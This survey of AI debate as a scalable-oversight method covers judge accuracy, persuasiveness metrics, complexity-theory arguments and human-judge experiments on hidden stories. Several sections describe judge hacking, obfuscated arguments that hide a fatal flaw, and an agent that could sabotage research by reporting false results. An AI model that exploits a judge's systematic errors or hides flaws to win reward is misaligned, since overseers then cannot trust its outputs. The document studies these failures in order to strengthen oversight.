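# Persuasiveness versus accuracy when a judge weighs competing advocates

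## What the judge must do, and how persuasiveness and accuracy are measured

When a judge must choose between two advocates arguing for opposite answers, the outcome depends on both which answer is true and which advocate argues better. An advocate's persuasiveness is how often it wins the verdict, whether or not its answer is true. The judge's accuracy is how often the verdict matches the correct answer. The two tend to go together because true claims usually have more evidence behind them, but they don't always. Courts have dealt with this problem for centuries. Since about 2018, AI safety researchers have also studied it in experiments with people and with language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots). They hope to use arguments between AI systems to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors do.

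An invented case shows the difficulty. A warehouse has burned down, and a judge must say whether the fire started in the wiring or in a space heater. Two advocates have read the inspector's file. The judge has not, and cannot. One advocate writes:

> The insulation behind the north wall had melted from the inside out. The heater's plug lay on the floor. The fire started in the wiring.

The other writes:

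> The old heater started this fire. Night staff had complained about it twice that winter, and it stood an arm's length from stacked cardboard, against the wall where the fire burned hottest. The wiring had passed inspection in the spring.

If the wiring was at fault, every sentence of the second summary except the last may still be accurate. That summary has more detail and a better story, but it never mentions the plug. The judge can notice the omission but cannot check whether the plug lay on the floor.

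Real transcripts look much like this. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes one in which two copies of the same model argue about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling. The judge has not read the story. One copy cites a character's plan to have many children and build up a community, and concludes that the family are missionaries. The other cites the grandfather's remark about a hundred million dollars and concludes that they want money. Each accuses the other of misreading the story.

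### The verdict as a training reward

A wrong verdict about one warehouse is a single error, but in AI training the same error can recur because the verdict can serve as the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's outputs, and the model is trained to produce outputs that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if those people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training produces models that sound truthful but may not be. Replacing the people with a judge model is cheaper but does not solve this problem.

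Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI agents argue before a human judge, in the hope that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Each agent maximises its probability of winning. Later experiments define the reward differently. Arnesen and colleagues reward each speech according to the judge's final confidence in the speaker's answer, averaged over the debates that continue from that speech. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ask a judge model for eight separate votes on a solution to a maths problem. If six votes go to the advocate that wrote the solution, that advocate receives a reward of 0.75 and the advocate attacking the solution receives 0.25.

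None of these formulas includes the correct answer. It can affect the reward only through the judge, so if long speeches or technical vocabulary win votes, training will produce them. Researchers call winning verdicts by exploiting a judge's systematic errors judge hacking. Kenton and colleagues saw it when they trained a model with no opponent and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Anyone who had the correct answers would reward those directly, so the experiments are a stand-in for questions whose answers nobody knows. They use questions with known answers so that researchers can check the verdicts afterwards.

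### Debate, consultancy and the judge alone

In a debate, two advocates (many papers say "debaters") defend opposing answers over a fixed or limited number of rounds, and the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Much of the evidence comes from a hidden-text setting, in which the advocates can read a source text and the judge cannot. The text usually comes from QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science-fiction stories. The judge sees the arguments and short quotations, and software checks that the quotations match the passage word for word.

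The simplest baseline is a judge who sees the question and the two answers but no arguments. The difference in accuracy between this judge and one who sees the arguments measures everything the advocates supplied, including plain information. In the hidden-text setting, this baseline is easy to beat. A judge who has not read the story is close to guessing, so almost any relevant quotation helps, and doing better than a guess does not show that the judge told the honest advocate from the dishonest one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) call this the weak baseline problem in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. The test is stricter where nothing is hidden, because the judge could in principle work out the answer alone. This is the case for the maths, logic and science questions that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs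 judging strong LLMs*. A judge who reads the whole source gives a rough upper limit on accuracy.

When a judge already has an opinion, the debate's effect should be measured against that prior belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ask each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate. They also set up the study so that about half the judges start with the right answer, because otherwise a high score after the debate might only reflect what the judges already knew.

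In consultancy, a single advocate argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and in most versions the judge may question the advocate. Michael and colleagues devised it as a worst case of RLHF. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that each round allowed as much argument as a round of debate, which leaves the second advocate as the difference between the two. The setup still gives debate an advantage. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues liken a win for debate to finding that hearing both sides every time beats hearing only the wrong side half the time, which few people would have doubted.

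Arnesen and colleagues took that gap apart, using hidden-text questions and a judge model that they had trained on human verdicts:

- With ordinary consultancy the judge was right 68% of the time.
- Averaging the verdicts from two separate consultancies, one for each answer, gave 72%.
- Putting both sets of speeches before the judge together, with neither advocate having seen the other's, gave 75%.
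- Full debate, where each side could reply to the other, gave 77%.

So most of the gain came from letting the judge compare a case for each answer. Rebuttal accounted for at most two points, and perhaps fewer, because the debate models' training also differed from the consultants'.

Forcing an advocate to defend an answer it would not have chosen is artificial, and some formats avoid this. In open consultancy, the consultant picks its answer. In open debate, one advocate picks and the other must take the opposite side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes its own solution and a critic is free to agree or disagree with it. These formats look more like real use, but their results depend on how often today's models choose correctly. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the advocate's own choice was right on 88%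 of the hidden-text questions, so a judge could do well on them by deferring to the advocate.

### What the measures capture

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known answer. For debate, researchers usually compute it with two copies of the same model as advocates, and for consultancy they average over cases where the consultant is assigned the true answer and cases where it is assigned a false one. Accuracy can be high even when the judge provides no supervision. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever answer the advocate chooses. Their advocate model chose correctly on more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so this judge would also score above 90% on them.

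Persuasiveness has a measure that needs no answer key. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, define an advocate's win rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the advocates swap sides and the researchers average the two results. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) keeps the same definition. To rank many advocates that have not all met, Khan and colleagues convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. An advocate rated $E_1$ should beat one rated $E_2$ with probability

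$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 10 and the 400 in the Elo formula are chess conventions with no deeper meaning. A 100-point lead predicts a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead predicts a 91% chance.

Truth advantage connects persuasiveness and accuracy by measuring how much more often the same advocate wins with the true answer than with the false one. Khan and colleagues express it in Elo points. They rate each model as two players, one that always argues for the correct answer and one that always argues for the incorrect one, and subtract the second rating from the first. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use the judge's probabilities. If the judge believes an advocate with probability 0.8 when it argues for the truth and 0.6 when it argues for the falsehood, their score is $\log 0.8 - \log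 0.6 \approx 0.29$. The two probabilities come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to one. Developers train current models for honesty, which may make them bad at lying. A measured truth advantage can therefore overstate how well the protocol would work with a more skilled liar.

A different design measures the pull of style separately from truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, apply a rhetorical device, such as padding or needless jargon, sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit of a detective story and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. They then fit

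$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{judge picks side A}) = \alpha + \beta X$$

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds and $X$ is $+1$ if side A uses the device, $-1$ if side B does and $0$ if neither does. A positive $\beta$ means that the device wins verdicts for whoever uses it, innocent suspect or culprit.

Many experiments also ask the judge for a probability, which allows calibration to be measured. A calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues sort verdicts into bands of ten percentage points and average the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To reward honest reporting, they score the judge by $\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct answer, and subtract 0.05 for each extra round requested. Before that deduction, a judge who answers 50% scores $-1$, one who gives 90% to the correct answer scores about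 $-0.15$, and one who gives 90% to the wrong answer scores about $-3.3$. Khan and colleagues use the Brier score, the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome. Calibration alone does not make a judge useful, since a judge who always says 50% on evenly balanced questions is perfectly calibrated.

A judge can err by endorsing a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. In a debate between two assigned answers, a judge who makes one error also makes the other. When the judge rules on a single proposed answer, as in consultancy or with a proposer and a critic, each error can occur without the other. Elasky and colleagues consider endorsement the worse error in training, since it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward. That seems right for the proposer, but it is less clear when the critic trains on the same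 verdict, as in the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, because each wrongful rejection then rewards the critic for a bad objection.

Plain accuracy can hide both errors. If 80% of the proposed answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 80% accurate but catches no mistakes. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. The F1 score for correct answers combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct answers that the judge approves. The score for incorrect answers is computed the same way from the "incorrect" verdicts. The judge who approves everything scores 0.89 on correct answers and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

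### An illustration with numbers

A toy model shows how these measures pull apart. It is an illustration and not a fit to any data. Let the probability that the true side wins be

$$P(\text{true side wins}) = \sigma(t + s), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, $t$ is the pull of truth on the judge, and $s$ is the true side's lead in skill, negative if it is the weaker side. With $t = 1$ and equally skilled advocates, the judge is right $\sigma(1) = 73\%$ of the time. (On the Elo scale, $t = 1$ is worth about 174 points.)

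If one advocate instead leads by 1.5 and defends the true answer half the time, the truth wins with probability $\sigma(2.5) = 92\%$ when that advocate defends it and $\sigma(-0.5) = 38\%$ when the other does. The average is 65%, so accuracy has dropped by eight points even though the judge's sensitivity to truth has not changed. An experimenter who gave the stronger advocate only true answers would have reported 92%, or 38% with only false ones. Pitting equal advocates against each other avoids this problem because, with $s = 0$, accuracy depends on $t$ alone.

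| Pull of truth, $t$ | Skill lead of the stronger advocate | Its win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 77% | 65% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 82% | 50% |

The highest win rate in the table belongs to the row where the judge might as well toss a coin. This does not depend on the logistic function. Write $w_T$ for how often an advocate wins with the true answer and $w_F$ for how often it wins with the false one. If it holds each half the time against the same opponent, then

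$$\text{win rate} = \frac{w_T + w_F}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{w_T - w_F}{2}$$

The win rate is an average, while accuracy depends on a difference, the truth advantage, so the win rate alone does not determine accuracy. A very high win rate does limit accuracy within the same match. If an advocate wins 90% of the time, averaged over true and false answers, the judge can be at most 60% accurate, and if it always wins, the judge is exactly 50% accurate. The same calculation applies to a lone consultant, and Khan and colleagues add that end point, 50% accuracy at a 100% win rate, when they fit lines to their consultancy results. For debate, they measure persuasiveness in a tournament between different models and accuracy in separate matches between copies of one model, which avoids this limit.

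The toy model's weakest assumption is that $t$, the pull of truth, stays constant however skilled the advocates are. The case for debate depends on two highly skilled advocates exposing each other's errors so well that $t$ grows, but they may instead overwhelm the judge with so much plausible detail that $t$ falls to zero.

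## Theory: why opposed advocates might lead a judge to the truth, and where the argument fails

The hope that skilled advocates make a judge more likely to reach the truth rests on a game that Irving and colleagues defined in 2018. Two advocates, Alice and Bob, each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. The judge then picks the advocate who gave the most true and useful information. One advocate's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by overlooking the other's mistakes. Unlike the advocates in a trial or in most of the later experiments, Alice and Bob choose their own answers, and they may even choose the same one.

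The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a lying advocate loses to a competent opponent, and training should make lying rare. The model trains by self-play, competing against copies of itself and learning from the results, as Go programs do. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and not in others. Even where it holds, training might not settle on honesty. They describe a possible cycle in which both advocates become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and are then beaten by an advocate that starts lying again.

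### One line of argument out of a million

Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one advocate has no reply that would change the judge's mind. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii on her second turn, she would have lost, because Bali was already enough to rebut Alaska.

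The judge reads only one of the many lines a debate could follow, and never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. With ten possible statements at each of six turns, there are a million possible lines. The one the judge reads is informative because each advocate chose the best available move at every turn. If Alice had known a stronger objection to Bali, she would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two professionals play Go. A beginner cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

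For debate to lead a judge to the truth, an advocate must be able to win by refuting a single claim, even if the opponent made several good ones. In competitive debate, by contrast, debaters lose credit for every point they leave unanswered. The single-claim rule is hard to apply when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that advocates state how confident they are in each piece, so that attacking a weak one succeeds only if the opponent overstated its strength. They concede that people often find such probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

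### What the PSPACE analogy shows

To make the argument precise, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program $H$ whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems require, then describes what each arrangement can settle. By itself the program can answer only easy questions. If one advocate supplies a proof for the program to check, it can settle any question in the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are quick to check even when they are slow to find. If a second advocate may reply, Alice wins a question $q$ when

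$$\exists x \; \forall y \quad H(q, x, y) = 1$$

that is, when she has a statement $x$ that no reply $y$ by Bob defeats. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns is one such problem.

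Debate can let a judge settle a question that would take too long to work out alone, such as how many primes lie in a large range. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are actually 25. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 below 50 and 10 above, so she has to misstate at least one, perhaps by claiming 11 in the upper half. Bob points to that half, and Alice must then count the primes in each half of it. After about seven rounds they disagree about one number, say 91, which Alice calls prime. The judge checks that 91 is 7 × 13, and Bob wins. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a range of $2^{100}$ numbers, far too many for anyone to check one by one, needs about 100 rounds.

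The judge in this example has little to do, but the theorem treats the judge as a program that always runs correctly and gives the advocates unlimited computing power. Bob needs that power because he must count the primes himself to identify the false half. The question must also split into parts whose answers combine by a known rule, as these counts do by addition. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real advocates to solve all of PSPACE. They infer from it that, above some threshold of judging ability, the advocates' capacity becomes the main limit on what a debate can settle. The theorem gives no way to tell whether people are above that threshold.

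### A premise that only the judge disputes

People can fall below it by disbelieving something that neither advocate disputes. Suppose the judge of the warehouse fire already suspects the heater. The advocate for the wiring cites an electricity log showing that the heater had no power that night. The other advocate accepts the log and argues about something else. The judge thinks such logs are often wrong and ignores this one. Because the debate follows a single line of argument that never addresses the log's reliability, nobody defends the log, which should have settled the case.

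Irving and colleagues connect this worry to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than whether it follows from the premises. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to judges who do well on independent tests of judgement, or changing the instructions. Some research found that people scored higher on science tests when the instructions directed them to knowledge instead of belief. It may also be enough to know which questions people judge badly and not use debate for those. The advocates would learn to influence the judge's bias, which helps if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and makes things worse otherwise.

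### The pixel game

Irving and colleagues tested the game on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their judge was a small neural network trained to identify a digit from a few random pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the game, both advocates see the whole image. One names the true digit and the other a false one, and they take turns revealing real pixels. The judge then picks whichever of the two digits it scores higher. The advocates simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, and the liar won if any of the nine false digits succeeded. The honest advocate still won 88.9% of the games with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

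Making the liar commit to a digit at the start made a large difference. When the liar did not have to commit, and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, the honest advocate's share fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. A liar who has named a digit cannot switch to another one that better fits the pixels already on view.

The experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it could not show what the second advocate added. A 2026 rerun also compared debate with consultancy. The advocates revealed four of 36 square patches, and the experimenters measured how often the first advocate committed to the true label. They used three image collections in two versions each, began with a judge trained only on random patches, and computed optimal play exactly. Debate beat consultancy on all six image sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points. Much of that gap arose because the consultant's accuracy fell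 by 3.1 to 22.8 points as it moved from random patches to the ones that most impressed the judge. Debate largely prevented this judge hacking, but even at its best setting it was at most 2.9 points better than averaging the judge's opinion over random patches.

The experimenters then trained judges on the games themselves, so that they could learn how the advocates select evidence. Here the advocates searched a large sample of moves, because exact play would have been too slow. When the judge could also see the labels that the advocates claimed, consultancy on the digits reached 94.4%. Two-turn debate reached 93.3% to 94.1%, depending on the scoring rule, and four-turn debate reached about 88% to 89%.

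Debate's lead in this game therefore came from the weaknesses of an untrained judge. Protection against such weaknesses is useful, because training cannot remove them all from a human judge, but the PSPACE argument predicts a different benefit. The game is also a poor test of that benefit, because the judge sees only four patches and so mainly lacks evidence, and there is no long argument for the advocates to narrow down to one checkable step.

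### When advocates can hide evidence but not forge it

Economists had studied interested advocates long before this, mostly assuming that an advocate may withhold a fact but cannot invent one. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sufficiently suspicious judge may not need a second advocate. Suppose a seller holds a certificate grading a product from 1 to 10, and may show it or stay silent. A seller with a 10 will show it, so silence implies at most a 9. A seller with a 9 will then show that, and so on, until silence can only mean a 1. The buyer learns the grade without competition between sellers, provided the buyer knows that the certificate exists and what the seller wants.

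A judge who takes evidence at face value cannot reason this way. Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition can protect such a judge if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Whenever the judge leans towards a wrong decision, some party must prefer the right one and have the evidence to bring it about. In the warehouse case, the advocate for the wiring mentions the heater's plug because the other advocate will not. The parties must also know all the relevant facts, and the judge must be able to verify whatever they show. If all the parties want to hide the same fact, competition between them does not help a naive judge.

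Real advocates sometimes stay silent because they have nothing to show. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, asked what an arbitrator should infer when silence is ambiguous. A simplified version with two possible outcomes gives the idea. A machine has broken down, and its maker and its owner are equally likely to be in the right. When the maker is right, it has proof 90% of the time. When the owner is right, the owner has proof only 50% of the time. If neither side produces any, the probability that the owner is right is

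$$\frac{0.5}{0.1 + 0.5} \approx 83\%$$

The arbitrator should rule for the owner, because the maker would probably have had proof if it were right. With this rule, the arbitrator errs in 5% of cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds proof 70% of the time, the average of the two parties' rates, has to guess in the other 30% of cases and errs in 15% of all cases.

Shin concluded that hearing the two parties is better than an investigation by an arbitrator who is, on average, as well informed as they are. This is because an arbitrator who hears both parties can place the burden of proof on the side more likely to have proof, which requires knowing how likely each side is to have it. In the simplified version, the advantage disappears if both sides are equally likely to have proof, as is roughly the case when two copies of one model argue about the same text.

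Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, assumed that the judge has too little time to hear everything. Five considerations each favour one side or the other, with equal probability, and the right verdict goes to the side with at least three. Both advocates know all five and can cite only those that really favour them, but the judge can hear just two in total. If a single advocate cites both, even the best rule gives the wrong verdict in 4 of the 32 possible cases. If one advocate cites a consideration and the other then answers with one, the best rule is wrong in only 3. This rule achieves it:

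| Consideration that the first advocate cites | Replies that win for the second advocate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

All five considerations carry equal weight, yet consideration 2 is a good reply to consideration 1 and consideration 3 is not. The value of a counterargument depends on what it answers, because an advocate who gives a reply other than the expected one reveals that the expected one was unavailable. A judge who compares the two points only on their merits ignores this information. The model relies on the demanding assumption that the judge fixes the rule in advance and makes sure both advocates know it. It also doesn't allow for disagreement about which side a consideration favours.

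In the hidden-text experiments, software checks the advocates' quotations, which nearly satisfies the economists' assumption that nobody can forge evidence. But the software checks only the quoted words, so an advocate can still misrepresent what a genuine quotation means, and the judge has no similar check on that.

### A flaw that neither side can find

The PSPACE argument depends on both advocates having unlimited computing power, and removing that assumption creates a serious difficulty. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates they had run with human advocates and judges. A dishonest advocate could often build an argument containing a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called these "obfuscated arguments" and had no remedy for them.

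Suppose a false proof has 1,000 steps, exactly one of them flawed, and neither advocate can tell which. Bob knows that the conclusion is false but can only challenge a step at random, so he exposes the flaw in about one of every 1,000 debates. Alice wins the rest, so training rewards her for such proofs. Bob would have to challenge 500 different steps for an even chance of finding the flaw, and 950 for a 95% chance. Splitting the proof into ten parts, then each part into ten, and again into ten, leaves less of the debate to read but keeps Bob's odds at one in $10^3$.

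A true proof always survives a random challenge and the false one survives 99.9% of the time, so a judge who began undecided learns almost nothing when a challenge finds no flaw. Accepting both proofs rewards obfuscation. Becoming stricter and rejecting both doesn't solve the problem, because it makes long honest arguments useless.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims that such a number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and asserts that each interval contains none. Both advocates can run the test, so they know that at least one of her assertions is false. To say which, her opponent Bob would have to factor the number, and a widely used form of encryption depends on this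 being impractical.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to forbid the kind of argument that hides a flaw. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) have Alice write out every step in a form that a person could check. Bob names the step he disputes, and the judge looks only at that step. If Bob can predict what a person would say about each of the 1,000 steps, he can find the bad one by going through them in order instead of guessing. His work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, even if Alice has unlimited computing power. The number of times the judge consults human opinion doesn't depend on the argument's length.

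They extend the method to questions on which people disagree. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice excludes a study because of a methodological flaw. She must state what share of people would see the flaw, say three quarters. If Bob objects, a group of raters considers the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters. The honest side then has at least a 60% chance of winning, and repetition can raise that chance.

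This version requires that small shifts in human opinion have only a limited effect on the conclusion. The number of human judgements grows with the square of $K$, a constant that measures this sensitivity, and does not depend on the argument's length. As written, the protocol takes millions of samples for a disputed step even when $K = 1$. Proofs of this kind are rarely written to keep constant factors small, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

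The main burden falls on Alice, who must produce an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. Some true conclusions may have no such argument of manageable length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that both advocates predict human judgement accurately, and acknowledge that this may overestimate the models.

One argument for a second advocate is that the classic theorems about a single prover fail once the judge relies on an outside source, such as human opinion, whose workings nobody can inspect. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops efficient single-prover protocols for computations that consult such a source. If these protocols cover enough of the questions that matter, a judge may get some of debate's theoretical benefits without a second advocate.

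### Asking the opponent for probabilities

The 2025 protocol still splits a claim into parts, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes the split, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each part. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's number is too high or too low. She earns a reward proportional to his error, but only if she has the direction right. The process repeats on the part she picked, and human judgement settles the last round.

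In the false proof of 1,000 steps, Bob can say that the conclusion is wrong and that each step has a 99.9% chance of being right. Both statements are consistent with exactly one flaw in an unknown place. Alice cannot find the flaw either, so she cannot show that any of his numbers is far off, and she now loses the debate. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can produce probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth, using only a limited multiple of her computing power.

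This protection has a drawback for an honest Alice. Suppose that her 1,000-step proof is correct and a dishonest Bob says the same things. Each of his numbers is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she gains almost nothing by challenging one of them. The protocol can reward her only if the argument is stable, meaning that if each part has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the whole has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong, for some small number $\rho$. When a proof needs all its parts, $\rho$ equals the number of parts. By contrast, suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so $\rho = 4$ however many studies there are.

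The guaranteed reward for an honest Alice is $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the depth of the splitting. With $\rho = 2$ and three levels, it is 1/16. If each level has ten parts and all are necessary, it is 1/10,000, which is no better than random challenges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect the method to suit conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, and they suggest leaving mathematical steps to software that checks formal proofs. Alice loses if her argument is unstable, even when she is right. The researchers consider this the safer error because the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

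In July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability. The corrected version still requires Alice to know the answer to every part she uses, and its guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each verdict. The amount of computation Bob needs also contains the factor $q2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts, and this is already about ten billion for $q = 10$. The procedure that constructs Bob in the proof needs the true answers, which nobody has in practice. So the theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but experiments would have to show whether ordinary training would find him.

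### Claims that the judge gets wrong

These protocols all end with a human judgement, and the proofs assume that it is right, or at least right on average. Suppose instead that a judge always misjudges the same 2% of claims. The judge would err on 2% of randomly chosen claims, but could err more often in a debate because the advocates choose which claim the judge sees.

If Alice gives a true argument of 50 steps, and the judge's errors fall independently on 2% of steps, the chance that at least one step is among them is

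$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

A dishonest Bob who can recognise that step will challenge it and win. With 200 steps, his chance rises to 98%. A dishonest Alice can exploit the same weakness by building a false argument whose only bad step is one the judge will accept. Asking the judge again does not help, because the judge will repeat a systematic error. Training on such verdicts therefore rewards judge hacking, even by an advocate that does not understand why the judge errs. The experiments on framing address how far real judges can be moved in this way, for instance by jargon or padding.

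Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this problem open in 2023, asking whether their results could still hold if the judge is wrong about some subset of questions. In 2025 Irving proposed a partial remedy in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may overwrite the judge's answers on any set of questions that makes up at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of all questions. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only when her argument would withstand any errors within that limit.

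The rule works badly for long proofs. If the questions are the 1,000 steps and $\epsilon$ is 2%, Bob may overwrite 20 of them, and he needs to overwrite only one to break the proof. The majority of studies holds up much better. If 667 of 1,000 studies are in favour, overwriting 20 still leaves 647. Irving's proposal thus protects the same kind of arguments as the stability condition, those with more evidence than they need.

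It also doesn't specify which set of questions the 2% refers to. People may be wrong about 2% of the questions they normally meet, while trained advocates may ask them mostly questions from that 2%. Researchers can observe the questions that trained advocates ask, but they would still have to assume that people's errors on those questions are rare. Checking Bob's limit is also difficult. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob early in the debate and asking it, on a sample of questions, which answers it would overwrite, but that copy would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate had reached the relevant questions.

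Another remedy is to replace the single judge with a jury, as Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026. Irving and colleagues had suggested a majority vote in 2018. The benefit depends on whether jurors make different mistakes. If each of 11 jurors independently has a 30% chance of misjudging a claim, the majority is wrong only 8% of the time. If the claim plays on a common misconception, so that each juror has a 60% chance of misjudging it, the majority is wrong 75% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. A dishonest advocate facing a jury would therefore look for misconceptions that most people share. There should be fewer of these than there are individual blind spots, so the advocate has less to exploit but still has an incentive to search.

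Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to establish before relying on this theory. Their case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to show that training had made the agent good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that the agent stays honest in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. Systematic judge error threatens the second claim, since an agent could become good at debate by exploiting the judge. It also affects the fourth. If 2% of research results are wrong at random, a company may be able to catch the important errors by repeating the work, but it has much less protection if the agent can choose which 2% are wrong.

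## Experiments in which people judge arguments about a text they cannot read

The proofs require an assumption about how often human judges are wrong. Three studies from New York University measured this by having people judge arguments about stories they had not read or had only minutes to skim. In the two studies from 2022, the arguments did not make judges more accurate. In the 2023 study, judges who heard two advocates were right more often than judges who heard one.

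### A story too long to check

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts of up to 6,000 words, mostly science-fiction stories. Paid writers read a whole text before writing questions about it. Two groups of people then answered each question, one with no time limit for reading the text and the other with 40 seconds, enough to skim or search for a word. About half the questions count as hard, meaning that most people in the 40-second group got them wrong. Few of the questions ask for a simple fact. In a sample of 500, about a third asked for the best description of something, almost as many asked why something happened, and more than a quarter called for interpretation.

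Such stories suit the experiment because people who have read one can usually answer questions about it, while judges who haven't know nothing about its fictional events. A new group of careful readers, voting in threes, matched the official answer on 89.1% of the hard questions. When Michael and colleagues asked judges for a probability before any argument, the judges gave one between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the hidden story as a stand-in for an expert's knowledge.

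Hiding a text from a judge is an imperfect stand-in for the judge's lack of expertise. A judge who hasn't read a story would understand the missing page if they saw it, but someone without training in chemistry might not recognise the decisive measurement even when looking at it.

### Two written arguments and ninety seconds

The closest test of a judge reading two advocates' summaries comes from Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 experienced writers and collected, for each question, one argument for the correct answer and one for a tempting wrong answer. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long, with up to three excerpts from the story. The writers had read the story but were not told which answer was officially correct. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended,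 the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong.

One question is about what showed the humility of Si Pond, a retiring space pilot. The official answer is that he didn't expect people to treat him as a celebrity in a fashionable bar, and the writer defending it quoted the scene in which a woman there recognises him. The other writer argued that it was his behaviour at a banquet in his honour, and quoted a line about wanting something more tangible than a gold watch. Both quotes are real, so the judge has to decide whether wanting a more practical gift is a sign of humility.

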